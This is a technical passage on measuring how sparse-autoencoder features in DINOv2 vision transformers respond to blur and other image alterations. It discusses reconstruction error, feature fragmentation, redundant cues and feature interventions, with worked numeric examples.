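DINOv2 treated the two kinds of image almost alike under blur, which was part of its training, but separated them clearly under alterations that were not. This fits the idea that a model learns to tolerate only the alterations used in its training.

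Here, d is the difference between the average distances that the tokens of real and generated images move under perturbation, divided by the spread. It doesn't measure sensitivity or describe any single feature. If the tokens of real images move by 0.30 on average and those of generated images by 0.40, with a spread of 0.10, then d is 1. If all three numbers are ten times smaller, d is still 1, although the tokens moved only a tenth as far. A low d could also mean that both kinds of image changed a lot, by the same amount.

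A 2-pixel blur is also stronger than the mild blur, as well as less like what DINOv2 was trained on, so the comparison can't separate the effects of strength and training. One could separate them by comparing the mild blur with an alteration of equal energy that was not used in DINOv2's training, such as noise in the same frequency band. If many features tolerate the blur but not the noise, training is a plausible reason, although noise also adds patterns of its own.

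*Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's patch tokens for 100 ImageNet pictures before and after Gaussian blur and a loss of resolution, and found that they stayed closely aligned even when the pictures looked badly degraded. A single feature can still disappear when the token as a whole barely changes. Suppose a token consists of two features with perpendicular directions and activations of 10 and 1.5. If the second activation falls to zero, that feature's sensitivity is 1, but the cosine similarity between the old and new tokens is still 0.99.

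Training on blur does not always make features less sensitive to it. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) measured how similar the SAE activations were for a picture and its blurred version, both in an ordinary vision transformer and in a copy fine-tuned on blurred images. The distributions of similarity scores were nearly identical for the two models, although fine-tuning had made the copy more robust. Fine-tuning is a much smaller intervention than full training, so this result doesn't rule out a larger effect in DINOv2, but it is a reason to measure the effect instead of assuming it.

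The most direct measurement would compare two models whose training differs only in whether it includes blur. Training such models now takes less compute. *FastDINOv2*, which trains on low frequencies first and adds patches of noise, cut the training time for a model on ImageNet from 16.64 to 10.32 GPU-days. The two models would have different features, so a researcher would need to compare their whole distributions of sensitivities.

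A simpler precaution is to include test manipulations that were not used in training. *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025) trained networks on images with varying amounts of Gaussian blur, then tested them on 15 other kinds of corruption. Training and test were only partly separate, because some of the 15 were other kinds of blur.

### Error in the sparse autoencoder

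An SAE splits a token **a** into a part that its features describe and an error **e**. If a prime marks the values for the altered picture, the change in the token is

a′ − a = (z′ − z)D + (e′ − e)

Feature sensitivities measure only the part of a token's change that the features account for. Suppose a filter moves a token by a distance of 5. The features account for a movement of 3, and the error moves by 4 in a perpendicular direction. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a profile of the features would miss the error's share of the squared change, which is 16/25, or 64 per cent.

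The SAE's reconstruction error is likely to grow on altered pictures because the SAE learned its dictionary from ordinary ones. The design of the DINOv2 dictionary may add to this error. Fel and colleagues built its directions from real token vectors, so every reconstruction is a sum of such vectors with nonnegative weights. If a filter produces a token outside all such sums, no activations can reproduce it exactly.

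Some evidence of this growth comes from SAEs trained directly on pixels. When Tolooshams and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the test images, reconstruction accuracy fell much more for standard SAEs than for a version built from a limited range of frequencies. The standard SAEs' error also rose sharply at resolutions above the one used in training. These results show that the problem occurs, but not how large it is for an SAE trained on DINOv2's tokens.

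Published reconstruction errors for SAEs are usually measured on unaltered images. Ro and colleagues report that their SAEs left 3.9 per cent of the variance unexplained in the base-sized DINOv2 and 11.5 per cent in the large one, measured on ImageNet's validation images. In the aircraft study, Sharma's SAE left 0.22 per cent unexplained on the test photographs. The error could be much larger for a blurred photograph in either study.

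Even an error measured on the altered pictures can look deceptively small. In many language models, a few activations are so large that most of the variance lies along a single direction. Let w be that direction's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan write the unexplained share of the total as

U_total = w · U_main + (1 − w) · U_rest

where U_main is the unexplained share along the dominant direction and U_rest the unexplained share in all the others. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes. For one language model, an SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the rest unexplained.

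Suppose w is 0.97 and a blur doubles U_rest from 0.2 to 0.4. The total rises only from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, which most readers would consider negligible. Vision transformers can have a similar imbalance. In the base-sized DINOv2, Ro and colleagues measured an error of only 0.1 per cent on the unusually large outlier tokens, so an average over all tokens makes the reconstruction of ordinary patches look better than it is.

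The best remedy is to report the reconstruction error alongside the sensitivity for every manipulation and strength, after removing any dominant direction and separating ordinary patches from registers and outliers. If the error doubles under a median filter but stays the same under a blur, the two sensitivities are not equally trustworthy.

Suresh and colleagues combine the error with the features' activity in one score for each input:

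F = ‖a − zD‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training inputs on which feature i fires. A feature that fires on 1 per cent of inputs adds 4.6 to the score for each unit of activation, while one that fires on half of them adds nothing. The score could rank manipulations by how far they move the tokens from the training data. The two terms are worth reporting separately, because a rare feature raises the score even when it fires correctly, as a snow feature should on a picture of snow.

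Training the SAE on altered pictures can reduce the error. The study of fine-tuned transformers did this with a mixture of clean and corrupted images. But the new dictionary may contain different features, including some for the corruptions, so researchers have to find any feature of interest again before testing it.

### One pattern split across several features

A dictionary may use several features for a pattern that people would regard as one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the SAE's training objective, which adds up a separate loss for each patch, so randomly rearranging a picture's patches would not change the total. The objective therefore doesn't favour covering a lawn with one feature over covering neighbouring patches with different ones, if both options reconstruct the patches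 equally well with the same number of active features per patch.

Fragmentation can make a stable pattern look sensitive. Suppose two features, A and B, share a lawn of ten patches, and each patch activates one of them at 2.0:

| | Patches with A | Patches with B | Summed activation of A | Summed activation of B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Slight blur | 3 | 7 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

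Feature A has a sensitivity of 0.5 and feature B of −0.75, but the dictionary's total response to grass has not changed. Someone who tested only A would conclude that it depends on fine detail. That is true in a narrow sense, since fine detail determines which fragment of the grass feature fires, but it is misleading about how the model represents grass.

Mencattini and colleagues changed the training objective to reduce fragmentation. Their SAE divides each patch's activations into a smooth part, which it estimates from the neighbouring patches, and a local part for boundaries and small objects. The objective penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part and similarities in the local part. On artificial data with known features, their SAE recovered the features better than a standard SAE in 288 of 300 settings.

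They also trained both kinds of SAE on DINOv2's tokens. For each labelled class of object or surface, they found the single feature that detected it best and expressed its accuracy (F1) as a percentage of a linear probe's. With TopK SAEs, this score rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of how closely activations followed the boundaries of labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. These scores measure agreement with human labels. They can't prove that the dictionary is right, because the correct features of DINOv2 are unknown.

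The new SAE reconstructs the tokens less accurately than the standard TopK SAE. Its explained variance was lower by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly from patch to patch and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. These figures are for variation between patches, so they don't directly measure how well the SAE captures gravel or other detail inside a patch. Changes between patches matter for features that respond to boundaries, such as the "local frequency transitions" in DINOv2, and smoothing could hide the changes that a test of these features needs to detect.

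A researcher using an existing dictionary can group features that have similar directions or fire on different parts of the same objects, then calculate one sensitivity from their summed activations. The researcher has to fix the group before the test, because choosing features by how they react to a filter would make the test circular.

Ranking features by importance can make this kind of problem worse. Delisle and Tan ranked the features of language-model SAEs by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. In the most affected models, about 47 of the top 50 features on average had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Each SAE had built the dominant direction from different fragments. Fel and colleagues used another definition of importance and a dictionary designed to be stable, so the DINOv2 depth features may not have this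 problem. Training a second dictionary and repeating the five filters would show whether the same families return.

### Cues that can replace each other

A feature can depend on a cue and still show zero sensitivity to its removal, because another cue may be enough to activate the feature. Suppose a railway feature activates at 4.0 when an image contains converging rails, sleepers that get closer together with distance, or both, and falls to zero only when both are gone. Removing either cue alone leaves the activation at 4.0, so the measured sensitivity to each is zero even though the feature responds to both.

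One way to divide the activation between the rails and the sleepers is to average each one's effect over both orders of removal. Removing the rails first does not lower the activation, and removing them after the sleepers lowers it by 4.0, so the rails' average effect is 2.0. The sleepers' average effect is also 2.0, and the two together account for the whole activation.

Tests of pairs can fail too. If three cues are each enough to make the feature fire, removing any two has no effect. Testing every combination of five manipulations is practical, since there are only 31, far fewer than the 8,000 passes of a RISE map. But a picture that has gone through five filters is very unnatural, so a fall in activation would be hard to attribute to the missing cues.

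Showing each cue alone avoids stacking filters. A rendered pair of converging rails on plain ground and a set of receding sleepers without rails would each activate this feature at 4.0, which shows that either cue is enough. If a cue alone doesn't activate the feature, the evidence is weaker, because an almost empty scene is also unlike the images the model was trained on.

Random masking can reveal redundant cues when they occupy different places. For example, a feature might have an activation of 4.0 when the rails, the sleepers or both are visible, and 0 when both are hidden. If each cue is independently hidden half the time, the average activation is 3.0. Each region's score is the average activation when that region is visible. The rails and sleepers each score 4.0, while a region with no effect scores 3.0, even though hiding either cue alone doesn't change the activation.

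### What the feature drives

Altering an image shows what a feature responds to, but not how much the feature affects the model's output. Sharma's deletions of aircraft features showed that a feature can respond strongly to blur and still have little effect on the output. Measuring that effect requires changing the feature itself while keeping the image fixed.

Stevens and colleagues do this by encoding a token, recording the SAE's error, changing one activation, decoding the result and adding the error back. Without the last step, replacing the token with its reconstruction would change the output even if no activation had changed. The terms that stay the same cancel, so changing feature k from zₖ to zₖ* gives

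a* = a + (zₖ* − zₖ)dₖ

Deleting one of the DINOv2 depth features removes its contribution to each distance score, and the importance ranking is based on that contribution. Deletion therefore measures the feature's effect on a head that researchers added. It does not show that the feature matters for any other task, or how similar features in earlier layers affect later ones.

A researcher can combine the two kinds of test by blurring the picture, restoring one feature to its original activation, and checking how much of the output recovers. Suppose blurring raises a model's depth error from 0.40 to 0.60 metres and restoring the feature brings it down to 0.55. The feature carries about a quarter of the blur's effect on the error. If other features carry the same information, the shares measured by restoring each one separately won't add up to the whole effect.

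Gu and colleagues use interventions for a different purpose, to see what a feature represents. They multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor on the patches where it is strongest, run the result through the rest of the encoder, and use a separate network to turn the tokens back into a picture. In one example, the images that activated a feature most strongly suggested that it responded to pale tail feathers, but it might instead have responded to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Increasing the activation turned the tail white in the reconstructed picture, which favours colour over the alternatives.

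They tested how useful these pictures were with the task described earlier, in which an AI model judges which of two new photographs activates a feature more. The judge already had examples with high and low activations. Adding the reconstructed pictures raised its accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model, and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other. With 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs for each, differences of less than a point could easily be chance. Improvement in seven of the eight combinations is more convincing than any single result, but the benefit is small.

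Gu and colleagues also found that interventions moved the target feature in the intended direction in 64.4 per cent of cases for patch features and 87.0 per cent for class-token features. They attribute the failures to limitations of the SAE and of the network that generates the pictures. A single reconstructed picture is therefore weak evidence about a patch feature, and a series made at different intervention strengths is better.

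For class-token features, they traced the activation back to the patches and pushed these along a combination of patch-feature directions. Once the combination included more than 32 patch features, the target feature responded more selectively to this push than to one along the raw gradient. This suggests that some class-token features draw on many patch features, in which case the sensitivity profile of any one patch feature would be a poor guide to them. In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) intervene on whole subspaces to study how these models represent geometry. This approach may suit information that many features share.

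Deleting a feature can add a component that was not in the original token. Suppose two features with directions p + u and p − u both have an activation of 2. Their sum is 4p, because the u parts cancel. Deleting the second leaves 2p + 2u, which halves the p component and adds 2u. In four language models, Delisle and Tan deleted only the parts of the most important features that lay outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100 per cent of the damage from deleting the whole features, which is consistent with broken cancellation being the main cause. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent in the affected models.
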